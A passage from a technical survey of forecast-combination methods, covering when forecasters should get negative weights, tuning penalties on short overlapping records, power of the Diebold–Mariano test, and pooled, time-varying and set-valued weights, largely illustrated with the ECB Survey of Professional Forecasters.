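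With 90 methods, there are 178 free weights. Taylor and Wang estimated them on 1,800 days, so K is well below T, but returns would fall below the value-at-risk on only about 45 of those days. They chose the two ridge penalties λ by fitting the weights on 75 per cent of each window and checking them on the rest. The table shows the percentage improvement over a simple historical benchmark, averaged over the six indices and five accuracy measures.

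| Methods in the pool | Days in the window | Simple average | Simplex | Simplex with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,800 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| 90 | 900 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| 27 | 900 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 900 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

The ridge penalty lowered the average improvement in four of these five cases. But with 90 methods and 1,800 days, it improved the average rank among the 20 methods compared from 8.9 to 7.5. This suggests the penalty often helped a little and sometimes hurt by a larger amount. Reducing the pool to six methods helped the simplex weights more than the penalty did, although Taylor and Wang picked the six partly for their expected accuracy.

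They also inferred a distribution for each method that had supplied only the two numbers, then averaged all 90 methods' probability distributions with equal weights. The improvement was 14.4 per cent with 1,800 days and 16.0 per cent with 900, compared with 14.1 and 15.0 per cent for averaging the thresholds. Averaging probabilities produces wider distributions and so more extreme loss forecasts, which helped because the 90 methods tended to underestimate the risk.

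## Whether any forecaster should get a negative weight

Negative weights can produce negative probabilities, so probability forecasts have to be combined with non-negative weights that sum to one. Point forecasts do not need this restriction, because a combined growth forecast of 1.4 per cent is legitimate even if every forecaster predicted 2 per cent or more. The only reason to ban negative weights for point forecasts is that the ban makes the combination more accurate.

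### When the best weight is negative

Take two unbiased forecasters. The worse one has an error e₁ with standard deviation σ₁, the better one has an error e₂ with a smaller standard deviation σ₂, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. If the worse forecaster gets weight w and the better one 1 − w, the error variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

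The denominator is the variance of e₁ − e₂, which is positive unless the errors always differ by the same amount. So w* has the same sign as the numerator and is negative exactly when ρ > σ₂/σ₁.

In a regression of the worse forecaster's error on the better one's, the slope is ρσ₁/σ₂, so the condition means a slope above one. The worse forecaster then tends to make the same errors as the better one, but larger. If the worse forecast is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, and if it is the lower, both are probably too low. With error variances of 1 for the better forecaster and 4 for the worse, and a covariance of 1.8, the slope is 1.8 and the best weights are 1.57 on the better forecaster and −0.57 on the worse. If the better forecaster predicts 2 per cent and the worse one 3 per cent, the combination predicts 1.43 per cent. If the slope is exactly one, the worse forecast is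 the better one plus noise and gets no weight.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, point out that the weights are most unstable when the forecasters are nearly alike. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.95, a forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation 10 per cent above the other's should get a weight of −0.38, but one whose standard deviation is 10 per cent below the other's should get 1.45. A short record can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

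With more than two forecasters, a forecaster's best weight is negative when the coefficients in a regression of that forecaster's error on everyone else's add up to more than one. This can happen without high correlations. Suppose four forecasters each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of three are uncorrelated with each other but each have a correlation of 0.4 with the fourth's. The coefficients for the fourth forecaster add up to 1.2, and the best weights are 0.375 for each of the three and −0.125 for the fourth. These weights give an error variance of 0.325, only slightly below the 0.333 from averaging the three.

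### Outcomes that nobody's forecast reached

Radchenko and colleagues checked how often outcomes between late 1999 and mid-2018 fell outside the range of individual forecasts in the ECB survey. A combination whose weights are non-negative and sum to one cannot match such outcomes. At the one-year horizon, GDP growth fell outside the range in 83 per cent of quarters, inflation in 43 per cent and unemployment in 37 per cent. They used revised data where possible, so some of these cases may reflect revisions.

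These figures show that the simplex is restrictive, but a negative weight helps only if the forecasters' disagreements predict the direction of the error. If forecasters who expect high growth are as likely to be far too low as far too high, extrapolating away from them does not improve the forecast.

Radchenko and colleagues add that predictable bias can make negative weights optimal even when the forecasters' unpredictable errors are uncorrelated. Suppose that past errors suggest one forecaster will be too low by 3 and another too low by 1, and that each also makes an independent error with variance 1. The best weights that sum to one are −1/6 and 7/6, with a mean squared error of 1.83, against 2 for the better forecaster alone. But anyone who knows the biases can do much better by adding them back and averaging the corrected forecasts, which reduces the mean squared error to 0.5.

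### How many forecasters it takes to cancel the gain

Suppose that, with everything known, allowing negative weights cuts the error variance to a fraction r of the best simplex value. Estimating free weights then multiplies it by (T − 1)/(T − K), the factor from section 2. The gain survives only if

r(T − 1)/(T − K) < 1, or K < T − r(T − 1)

Roughly, the number of forecasters divided by the number of periods must be smaller than the proportional gain, 1 − r. The two-forecaster example has r = 0.543, a gain of 0.457. The table shows what would happen to a gain of that size in larger panels, relative to the best simplex weights.

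| Forecasters (K) | Error variance, T = 20 | Error variance, T = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 2.06 | 0.85 |
| 19 | 10.31 | 1.01 |

With 20 observations, estimating free weights for ten forecasters is enough to cancel a gain of 46 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair to free weights, because simplex weights also have to be estimated. If estimation raises the simplex combination's error variance by 10 per cent, free weights still give a lower error variance with ten forecasters (1.03 against 1.10), but a higher one with eleven (1.15).

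Gains from negative weights are probably smaller in a survey. In section 5's example, ten forecasters react differently to one shock, and the best weights have an error variance of 0.61. The best simplex weights average the five forecasters who react less and have an error variance of 0.74. The ratio r is therefore 0.82, and free weights would need 51 quarters of data to beat the simplex weights.

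Once the number of forecasters K reaches the number of observations T, free weights perform worse however small r is. For panels that large, the practical question is whether to allow a limited amount of negative weight.

### Why a wrong constraint can help

Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma asked whether any asset in a portfolio should get a negative weight in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (2003). Banning negative weights should increase risk if the best portfolio has some, yet investors who imposed the ban often did better. Jagannathan and Ma explain this by the equivalence, mentioned in section 3, between the ban and a shrunken covariance matrix. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

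Let Σ be the estimated covariance matrix of the forecasters' errors, w the simplex weights with the smallest estimated variance, and V that variance. As in section 3, ρᵢ is now the amount by which forecaster i's covariance with the combination exceeds V. It is zero for every forecaster with a positive weight, so ρ′w = 0, and

Σw = V1 + ρ

In matrix form, the adjustment from section 3 is

Σ̃ = Σ − (1ρ′ + ρ1′)

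Since the weights sum to one,

Σ̃w = Σw − 1(ρ′w) − ρ(1′w) = V1 + ρ − 0 − ρ = V1

Under Σ̃, every forecaster has the same covariance with the combination, which is the condition for the Bates–Granger weights. To check that w is a minimum, add any changes z that sum to zero. The adjustment terms vanish from z′Σ̃z, so

(w + z)′Σ̃(w + z) = V + z′Σz ≥ V

No other weights that sum to one do better under Σ̃, even if some are negative.

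For example, suppose three forecasters have error variances of 1, 3 and 5, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are 1.62, −0.20 and −0.42, while restricting the weights to the simplex puts all the weight on the first forecaster. The excesses ρᵢ are 0, 0.56 and 1.01. In the adjusted matrix, the first forecaster's correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.73 with the second and to 0.58 with the third.

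If the correlation of 0.9 was partly due to chance, as the highest correlations in a large panel usually are, the adjustment moves the estimate closer to the true value. An upper limit on weights instead raises the covariances of forecasters who reach it. This guards against giving too much weight to forecasters whose errors looked unrelated to everyone else's only by chance.

Jagannathan and Ma found that, with negative weights banned, the plain sample covariance matrix did as well as estimates based on factor models, shrinkage or daily data. That suggests the ban and the better estimates have much the same effect. *A Note on "Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios"* (Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, 2019) corrected the proof of the article's second proposition, but the equivalence is the first proposition.

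The equivalence does not show that Σ̃ is closer to the truth than Σ. If the correlations really are 0.9, the constraint raises the error variance in the example from 0.46 to 1. The adjusted matrix also cannot replace the constraint when K exceeds T + 1. There are then nonzero changes z in the weights that sum to zero and have z′Σz = 0, so other weights, including negative ones, tie with w under Σ̃, and the constraint is still needed to rule out the negative ones.

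### Allowing a little negative weight

Radchenko and colleagues propose estimating the weights with a negative lower limit, −c, where c is a tuning parameter. Error variance is a quadratic function of the weights, so the first steps away from the simplex reduce it the most. In the two-forecaster example, moving the weight halfway from zero to −0.57 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction.

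They compare five ways of applying the limit. Three adjust the weights after estimation, and the other two build the limit into the minimisation. The table shows the results for the three forecasters above with c = 0.1.

| Method | Weights | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.62, −0.20, −0.42 | 0.46 |
| Raise low weights to −0.1, then rescale all weights | 1.14, −0.07, −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Raise low weights to −0.1, then rescale only the others | 1.20, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.73 |
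| Shrink low weights in proportion until the lowest is −0.1 | 1.15, −0.05, −0.10 | 0.77 |
| Minimise variance with no weight below −0.1 | 1.20, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.73 |
| Minimise variance with a cap on the sum of absolute weights | 1.10, 0, −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Simplex | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

Giving two forecasters weights of −0.1 achieves half of the possible gain. The cap on the sum of absolute weights is the LASSO penalty from section 3 written as a constraint, with the weights also required to sum to one.

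In *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues developed a formula for how much estimating the weight increases the error variance. If the estimated weight ŵ is independent of the next errors, estimating it adds var(ŵ) × var(e₁ − e₂). A lower limit on the weight reduces var(ŵ) but biases the weight upward. For two forecasters, Radchenko and colleagues prove that if ŵ is unbiased, the best limit is the true optimal weight. Anyone who knew that weight would not need to estimate it, but they argue that a good limit is easier to find than the weight.

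They illustrate this with a million simulated records of 30 periods. In one design, the true optimal weight on the worse forecast is −0.29 and the best limit is −0.26. That limit gives a mean squared error of 1.123, against 1.107 for the true weight. A limit of zero gives about 1.25, because it nearly always discards the worse forecast. By the formula above, having no limit gives roughly 1.13, so nearly all of the gain over a limit of zero comes from allowing the negative weight and very little from limiting it. Estimation error is a minor problem with only two forecasts and 30 observations, but not in a survey.

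### Negative weights on the ECB survey

Radchenko and colleagues then tried the method on the ECB survey. They dropped infrequent respondents and estimated each covariance from the rounds that both forecasters had answered. A matrix built this way may not be a valid covariance matrix, so they replaced it with the nearest valid one. At least 40 per cent of the unlimited weights were negative for every variable, and for GDP growth two years ahead they ranged from −30 to 25.

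The test covered 16 quarters from the second quarter of 2014, with all earlier data available for estimation. The table gives mean squared error relative to the simple average for the method that caps the sum of absolute weights, which did best overall. A larger c allows more negative weight. In the last row, c was chosen each quarter using only earlier data. Weights were estimated on the first 80 to 95 per cent of that record, and the c that forecast the rest best was used.

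| Limit | Inflation, 1 year | GDP, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | GDP, 2 years | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.96 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 3.81 | 5.34 | 4.63 |
| c = 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| c = 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| c = 0 (simplex) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
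| Chosen from earlier data | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Radchenko and colleagues emphasise the gains over equal weights, which exceed 10 per cent for inflation one year ahead and reach about 20 per cent for GDP growth. Non-negative weights that sum to one already achieved most of those gains. With c chosen from earlier data, allowing negative weights changed the inflation errors by less than 1 per cent and reduced the GDP errors by 1 per cent at one year and 4 per cent at two. Negative weights made a large difference only for unemployment, 34 per cent at one year and 11 per cent at two.

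The gain for unemployment may come mostly from correcting bias. Euro-area unemployment fell from above 11 per cent to below 9 per cent during the test, and if forecasters kept expecting a slower fall, a negative weight on the most pessimistic ones would have lowered the combined forecast. The benchmark had no such correction. The 16 quarters contain only about four non-overlapping one-year periods and two non-overlapping two-year periods, so one steady decline could account for the whole result.

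Many methods still restrict weights to the simplex. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) repeats the condition ρ > σ₂/σ₁ but uses multiplicative updates, which keep the weights non-negative.

### Comparing sets of weights

According to Wang and colleagues, Gunter and Aksu in 1992 compared non-negative regression weights with unrestricted weights and with weights that sum to one. Zou and colleagues study the same choice theoretically and also consider weights between 0 and 1 with any sum, and weights whose squares sum to one. In the table, S is the sum of the squared current forecasts.

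| Allowed weights | Exact zeros | Limit on the combined forecast's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No | None |
| Sum to one | No | None |
| Each between 0 and 1 | Possible | K × S |
| Simplex | Possible | S |
| Squares sum to one | No | S |

As explained in section 3, each added constraint worsens the fit to past data and tends to increase the bias. This does not show whether weights that sum to one fit better or have less bias than weights between 0 and 1, because neither set contains the other. Adding a constant to the unrestricted regression improves the fit further and removes the bias.

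Zou and colleagues' conditions for unique weights and for exact zeros require F′F to be invertible, so they don't apply when K exceeds T. The geometric argument in section 3 still applies in that case if the weights are restricted to the simplex.

Their simulations use 10,000 observations and 10 or 11 models, each with at most four of 42 predictors. The table gives the average squared error on the estimation data for three of the 16 designs.

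| Design | Any weights | Sum to one | Between 0 and 1 | Simplex | Squares sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent predictors, none shared between models | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 6.10 | 3.80 |
| Correlated predictors, none shared | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 2.10 | 1.65 |
| Extreme values common, some predictors shared | 7.97 | 9.01 | 34.42 | 48.03 | 25.77 |

Simplex weights do badly in the first design because each model explains a different part of the outcome. The right combination adds the parts up, with a weight of about one on each model. Survey respondents each forecast the whole outcome, so their weights should sum to roughly one, and we can learn little about them from this result.

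In the third design, the simplex fits the estimation data six times worse than unrestricted weights, but Zou and colleagues report that it forecasts new data better when extreme values are common and models share predictors. They attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible even with 10,000 observations and about ten weights. The predictors in those designs have infinite variance, so a few extreme observations largely determine the weights.

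Zou and colleagues advise choosing the constraint set by purpose and prior belief. Someone who wants to identify a few useful forecasters should choose a set that allows exact zeros, and someone who wants to diversify should choose one that does not. They also offer a data-driven procedure that splits the record at random into three parts, one to fit the models, one to estimate the weights under each constraint, and one to measure the errors. It then picks the constraint with the shortest prediction interval.

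This procedure needs a long record. A survey has no models to fit, so 20 quarters would leave ten for estimating the weights and ten for measuring the errors. With only ten errors, a 90 per cent interval extends to the largest, so the choice of constraint would depend on the worst quarter under each.

### What would settle the question

With more forecasters than observations, the case for negative weights depends on whether some forecasters persistently exaggerate the errors that others make. Researchers could test this by regressing each forecaster's error on the average error of the rest, which requires estimating one slope per forecaster instead of a full covariance matrix. The ECB survey's 112 rounds contain five separate 20-quarter windows. Negative weights could exploit a stable pattern if the forecasters with the steepest slopes in one window also had them in the next, but would mostly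 fit noise if the slopes were unrelated across windows.

A forecasting test would also have to separate the effect of negative weights from that of bias correction. It could compare the simplex with a small allowance of negative weight, giving both a constant term and choosing the allowance only from past data. ℓ2-relaxation, from section 5, also has versions with and without the ban on negative weights. Running both on the same survey panel, with the same covariance estimate and treatment of missing answers, would isolate the effect of the ban.

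Panels from other economies and periods would add more evidence than further variables from the ECB survey. Negative weights would be justified if they improved forecasts across those panels with the constant term included. If the improvement disappeared when the constant was added, that would suggest the weights had been correcting for bias.

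## Choosing a penalty and detecting a gain on a short record

The amount of negative weight allowed is a tuning parameter, and so is the λ in every penalty. Some economists choose these parameters from past data. Others prefer rules with little or nothing to tune, such as equal weights, simplex weights, or an average of the few forecasters with the best recent records. The evidence rarely shows which approach is better, because economists have to use the same short record to choose λ and to test whether that choice improved the forecasts.

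### Cross-validation when errors overlap

Cross-validation hides part of the record and tests how well weights estimated on the rest predict it. With 20 quarters, the leave-one-out version has four steps:

1. Set one quarter aside.
2. For each candidate λ, estimate the weights on the other 19 quarters and note the squared error in the quarter set aside.
3. Repeat for all 20 quarters.
4. Use the λ with the lowest average squared error.

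Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022) choose their penalties this way in *Flexible global forecast combinations* and note that the procedure is valid if the combined forecast's errors are uncorrelated.

One-year-ahead errors from a quarterly survey do not meet this condition because they overlap. Each quarterly surprise enters four consecutive errors. If the surprises are independent and equally large, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Twenty such errors then give about as much information about the mean squared error as seven or eight independent ones.

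Correcting a single forecaster's bias is the simplest tuning problem, and cross-validation already fails on it. Suppose that a forecaster is unbiased, but someone who is unsure of this corrects the next forecast by a fraction s of the average past error. A heavier penalty on corrections means a smaller s, and the best s here is zero. With 20 overlapping errors of variance 1, the expected leave-one-out score is

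1 − 0.289s + 0.190s²

which is lowest at s = 0.76. The score there is 0.89, so the correction appears to cut the mean squared error by 11 per cent. On the next forecast it raises the mean squared error by 11 per cent. The quarters next to each hidden quarter contain most of the same surprises, whereas the next forecast has no such neighbours in the record. With independent errors, the expected score would be lowest at s = 0.

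One remedy is to also leave out the three quarters on each side of the hidden quarter. In the middle of a 20-quarter record, that leaves 13 quarters for estimating the weights of 23 or 63 forecasters.

Rolling validation instead works forward through the record one quarter at a time. At each past date, it estimates the weights for every λ from the outcomes known at the time and makes the forecast. This avoids the problem of neighbouring quarters but uses up data quickly. A one-year-ahead forecast for quarter t comes from a survey taken when the latest published outcome was for quarter t − 4, so if the weights need at least ten outcomes, the first forecast that can be scored is for the 14th quarter. That leaves only seven scores, covering less than two separate years, and a single surprise can decide which λ does best.

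### Tuning with and without hindsight

Gains shrink when researchers must choose the tuning parameter without knowing the results. In the test by Radchenko and colleagues in section 7, the allowance of negative weight that worked best in hindsight cut the mean squared error by an average of 37 per cent across six targets, relative to the simple average. The allowance chosen from earlier data cut it by about 20 per cent.

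Diebold and Shin never test the peLASSO with a λ chosen from past data. The nearest comparison is between its 7 per cent gain when λ is chosen with hindsight and the 4 per cent gain from averaging the best past performers, which needs no λ. For probability forecasts, the untuned simplex nearly matched the best ridge penalty (section 6), so even perfect tuning would have added little.

Thompson and colleagues compare a λ fixed at 0.1 with one chosen by cross-validation, using a ridge penalty on the weights and ECB survey forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. When weights only have to sum to one, tuning reduced the average ratio of mean squared error to that of the simple average from 1.06 to 0.84 in 2017–19, and from 1.05 to 0.97 in 2020–21. For simplex weights, which must also be non-negative, tuning changed the ratio from 0.99 to 1.00 in the first period and from 1.01 to 1.00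 in the second. Tuning therefore seems worthwhile when weights can be negative, even with an imperfect procedure, but it makes little difference on the simplex.

### The test of equal accuracy

Most of these studies use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 to judge whether one forecast is really more accurate than another. For each quarter, it takes the difference between the two squared errors, dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ². The null hypothesis is that the average of dₜ is zero in the long run. For one-year-ahead forecasts made every quarter, the test statistic is

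DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 2γ₃)/n]

where d̄ is the average difference over n quarters and γₖ is the covariance between differences k quarters apart. The formula stops at γ₃ because errors four or more quarters apart share no surprises. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects equal accuracy if DM exceeds 1.645.

In small samples the test rejects too often, because the estimates of γₖ are poor. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies DM by

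√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

where h is the number of quarters ahead. With h = 4, the factor is 0.95 for 65 quarters, 0.82 for 20 and 0.71 for 12.

### How many quarters a 7 per cent gain requires

Suppose that the simple average has an RMSE of 1.50 and a better method has one of 1.40, as in Diebold and Shin's experiment. How long a record would it take to detect the difference? The calculation below assumes that:

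- both methods' errors have mean zero and are jointly normal with correlation r
- the errors overlap as described above
- the researcher chose the method before seeing the data
- the one-sided test at the 5 per cent level should have an 80 per cent chance of finding the gain

Under these assumptions, the variance of dₜ is 2(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ − 2r²σ₁²σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two RMSEs. The overlap multiplies the variance of the average difference by 1 + 2(0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25²) = 2.75. The normal distribution requires the expected DM to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, so

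n = 2.487² × 2.75 × var(dₜ) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)²

| Correlation between the two methods' errors | Quarters needed | Years | Chance of detection with 65 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 711 | 178 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 382 | 95 | 27% |
| 0.98 | 175 | 44 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 105 | 26 | 62% |

Diebold and Shin's test statistic, DM = 1.06 on 65 quarters, leads to a similar estimate without the assumptions about normality and overlap. If the true gain equals the observed one and the noise stays the same, DM grows with the square root of n, so reaching 2.487 takes 65 × (2.487/1.06)², or about 358 quarters. The ECB survey would reach that length around 2088.

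A p-value of 0.15 on 65 quarters is therefore weak evidence for or against the peLASSO. Low power also means that a significant result would probably have overstated a true gain of 7 per cent, because with the noise in this experiment only an RMSE reduction of about 11 per cent or more would have been significant. If the true gain were half as large, the table's figure of 382 quarters would rise to about 1,340.

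Two similar methods are easier to compare, as the bottom row shows, but they rarely differ by 7 per cent.

### Many methods and one survey

The calculation assumed one method chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 20 methods that are no better than the simple average, and their results are independent, at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level 64 per cent of the time. Diebold and Shin tried 16 fixed window lengths for their rule that picks the best past average, and the lowest p-value was 0.07. With 16 independent methods that had no advantage, the lowest p-value would be 0.07 or less 69 per cent of the time. Rules that differ only in window length are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 7 per cent.

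Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) accounts for such searches. It takes the largest average gain among all the methods tried, adjusts the data so that no method has a true advantage, and resamples the quarters many times to count how often chance alone produces a gain that large. *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* (Chen and Maung, 2020) uses it alongside the Diebold–Mariano test.

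The check covers only the methods that a researcher includes. At least nine studies have tested combination methods on the ECB survey, and the later researchers knew what had worked in the earlier ones. No single paper can correct for that. A survey that researchers had not already used to compare these methods would provide a cleaner test.

### Forecasters who come and go

The results also depend on how researchers handle missing forecasts. Suppose a combination gives forecasters A, B and C weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they predict growth of 1, 2 and 2 per cent. The combined forecast is 1.5 per cent. If A skips the next round and the others repeat their forecasts, rescaling the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the combined forecast to 2 per cent without any news.

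Rescaling is the same as filling in A's missing number with the weighted average of the other forecasts, so two methods with different weights fill the same gap with different numbers. *Online learning and forecast combination in unbalanced panels* concludes that the performance of different methods can't be compared on a panel with gaps, and fills the gaps in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968–2013 before comparing methods.

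The simple average of a large panel is much less exposed to this problem. If one of 60 respondents drops out and their forecast was a full point below the average, the average rises by only about 0.02 points. A simplex combination of three forecasters can change a lot when one drops out, and a combination that puts all its weight on a single forecaster has no forecast when that person does not reply.

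In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (2008; journal version 2009), Capistrán and Timmermann found that entry and exit can have a large effect on how conventional methods perform in real time, and they proposed two solutions. One is the regression on the simple average from section 2, which needs only the average forecast of whoever responds. The other fills the gaps in the panel with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating how the forecasters relate to one another and replacing the missing forecasts with the values those estimates imply.

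Choosing the panel can also let future information into a test. Diebold and Shin's tests begin in late 2000, when nobody could have known that their 23 regular respondents would still be answering in 2016. Thompson and colleagues kept the 34 who had given at least 40 forecasts of every target by the end of 2019, but their first test period is 2017–19. If persistent respondents are also more accurate, both panels are somewhat better than the ones available at the time. The simple average of the same panel would benefit too, so this may matter less for comparisons between methods.

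### Pooling several forecast targets

The survey collects several forecasts from each person every quarter, and someone who forecasts inflation well may also forecast unemployment well. Thompson and colleagues use this to get more from a short record. Their six targets are growth, inflation and unemployment, one and two years ahead. They estimate a set of weights for each target m by minimising

∑ₘ [wₘ′Σₘwₘ + λ∑ᵢwᵢₘ² + γ∑ᵢ(wᵢₘ − w̄ᵢ)²]

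where Σₘ is the error covariance matrix for target m and w̄ᵢ is forecaster i's average weight across the targets. They also rescale the targets so that the hardest one does not dominate. With γ = 0, each target has its own weights. A very large γ gives all targets the same weights, which amounts to averaging the six covariance matrices.

For example, suppose the difference between two forecasters' errors has variance 1 for each of two targets, and the best separate weights on the first forecaster are 0.9 and 0.5. Setting γ = 0.5 and λ = 0 moves these weights to 0.8 and 0.6.

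In simulations with 50 forecasters and 50 periods, common weights did much better than separate ones when forecasters were about equally good at every target, but could do worse when skill at one target was a poor predictor of skill at another. In both cases, an intermediate γ did nearly as well as the better of the two. In the simulations, λ and γ were chosen on a second sample as long as the first, which is not available from a survey.

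Thompson and colleagues first compared values of γ on the ECB data with hindsight. For every target and type of weights, some positive γ beat separate weights over 2015–19 under at least one way of grouping the targets. This was almost certain, since they tried 30 values and the smallest practically reproduce separate weights. Forcing targets to share weights was riskier. In one case it reduced the errors for growth and inflation two years ahead by about 15 per cent but increased those for unemployment by about 40 per cent.

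They then chose γ by cross-validation. The table shows the mean squared error relative to the simple average, averaged over the six targets.

| Weights | λ | Separate, 2017–19 | Pooled, 2017–19 | Separate, 2020–21 | Pooled, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to one | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Sum to one | Tuned | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Simplex | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
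| Simplex | Tuned | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average of the best subset | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Pooling helped unrestricted weights most when λ was fixed and much less once λ was tuned, probably because γ also shrinks the weights toward equality. When the weights were restricted to the simplex, pooling gained about 1 per cent.

The averages hide large differences between targets. In the second row, the pooled ratio for 2017–19 ranged from 0.42 to 1.56 across targets. The first test period has 12 quarters and the second has eight. Pooling the six targets adds less information than six independent targets would, because one recession disturbs all of them. Thompson and colleagues think equal weights are probably suitable for the years after the pandemic until more data are available.

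### Weights that change over time

Pooling does not help if a forecaster's skill changes. A moving window allows for change, but it drops old quarters abruptly and someone has to choose its length. Chen and Maung instead let each weight follow a smooth curve over time. To estimate the weights at a given date, they run a regression that counts nearby observations more than distant ones and gives each weight a level and a slope. A forecast is made at the end of the record, where there are no later observations, so they add a mirror image of the most recent ones to reduce the variance.

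When forecasters outnumber observations, they add a selection step:

1. Run the local regression with a LASSO penalty at each date, to get a first estimate of every forecaster's weights over time.
2. Treat each forecaster's whole curve as one group, and run the regressions again with a penalty called group SCAD, which either keeps or drops the entire curve.

SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) was introduced by Jianqing Fan and Runze Li in 2001. Unlike the LASSO, it stops penalising weights that are clearly large, so strong forecasters keep their full weight. The penalty per unit of weight depends on a first estimate of that weight. Weak forecasters, with estimates up to λ, face the full penalty of λ per unit, which then falls steadily to zero at 3.7λ. With λ = 1, the penalty per unit is 1 for an estimate of 0.5, 0.63 for an estimate of 2, and zero for an estimate of 4.

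Chen and Maung prove that the method finds the right forecasters with a probability approaching one as the record grows, even if K grows faster than T. The proof assumes that:

- only a few forecasters have non-zero weights, and these weights are not too close to zero
- the weights change smoothly, without sudden breaks
- the forecasts of the relevant and irrelevant forecasters are not too collinear
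- the errors of the best combination are uncorrelated over time

They relax the last assumption only when there are few forecasters. A quarterly survey of one-year-ahead forecasts violates that assumption, and the third may not hold because professional forecasts are collinear.

A five-year record is also too short for the method in practice. Around each date, Chen and Maung use a share of the record proportional to [log(K + 1)/T]^(1/5). With 23 forecasters, 20 quarters and a constant of 1, 48 levels and slopes must be estimated from the latest 13 quarters. The user must also choose four penalty parameters, two by cross-validation and two by an information criterion that penalises each forecaster kept.

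Their simulations use longer records. With two relevant forecasters, 100 irrelevant ones and 50 observations, the method selected exactly the right pair in 70 per cent of runs and had a mean squared error of 1.62, of which 1 was unpredictable. With 150 observations, these figures were 81 per cent and 1.24.

Chen and Maung also forecast quarterly US stock returns from 13 predictors, using data from 1947, so K was far below T. Over the last 20 quarters, the group SCAD method had a lower error than equal weights, the historical average return and the peLASSO. The evidence that it beat equal weights was borderline, which they attribute partly to the short test period. Without the selection penalty, time-varying weights were less accurate than both equal weights and the historical average.

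### How uncertain the weights are

A different approach is to ask how precisely the record determines the weights. The usual confidence intervals do not work on the simplex, because many of the best weights may be exactly zero and an estimate cannot fall below that. Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, offer a method with no tuning parameter and no simulation. In the terms of section 3, it tests every possible set of weights as follows:

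1. Calculate cᵢ, the average product of forecaster i's error and the error of the combination that uses the candidate weights.
2. If the candidate weights are the best ones, the true cᵢ are equal for all forecasters with a positive weight and at least as high for the rest. Measure how far the estimated cᵢ are from this pattern, relative to their sampling noise.
3. Compare the distance with a critical value from the chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are K − 1, minus one for each excluded forecaster whose inequality holds with room to spare, but never fewer than one.
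4. Keep the candidate if the distance is below the critical value.

The remaining candidates form the confidence set. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, have uncorrelated errors, and have a record of 20 independent quarters. If the sample variances and covariance equal the true ones, the 95 per cent set for the first forecaster's weight runs from 0.22 to 0.78. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the set covers every weight from 0 to 1.

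The method requires a well-behaved estimate of the noise in the K values of cᵢ, including the inverse of a (K − 1) × (K − 1) covariance matrix. With 23 forecasters and 20 quarters, the usual estimate of this matrix cannot be inverted. In Canen and Song's simulations, which have at most seven candidate groups of 100 to 1,000 people each, the 95 per cent sets contained the true weights in 94.5 to 99.7 per cent of runs. They apply the method to minimum wages in Alaska and describe forecast combination as one of its other uses.

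Candelon and Roccazzella (2024), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*, combine nine forecasts of euro-area inflation for the current calendar year and test whether each forecast's true weight is zero. Five of the forecasts come from ECB staff, the European Commission, the IMF, the OECD and the average of the ECB survey, and four come from statistical models. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to one. When a forecast's true weight is zero, its estimated weight is therefore above zero only about half the time, so the p-value is half the usual chi-squared one.

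The table shows the weights of the ECB staff forecast and of an ARIMA model, which predicts inflation from its own past. P-values are in brackets.

| Covariance estimate | ECB staff, 2009–21 | ECB staff, 2009–22 | ARIMA, 2009–21 | ARIMA, 2009–22 |
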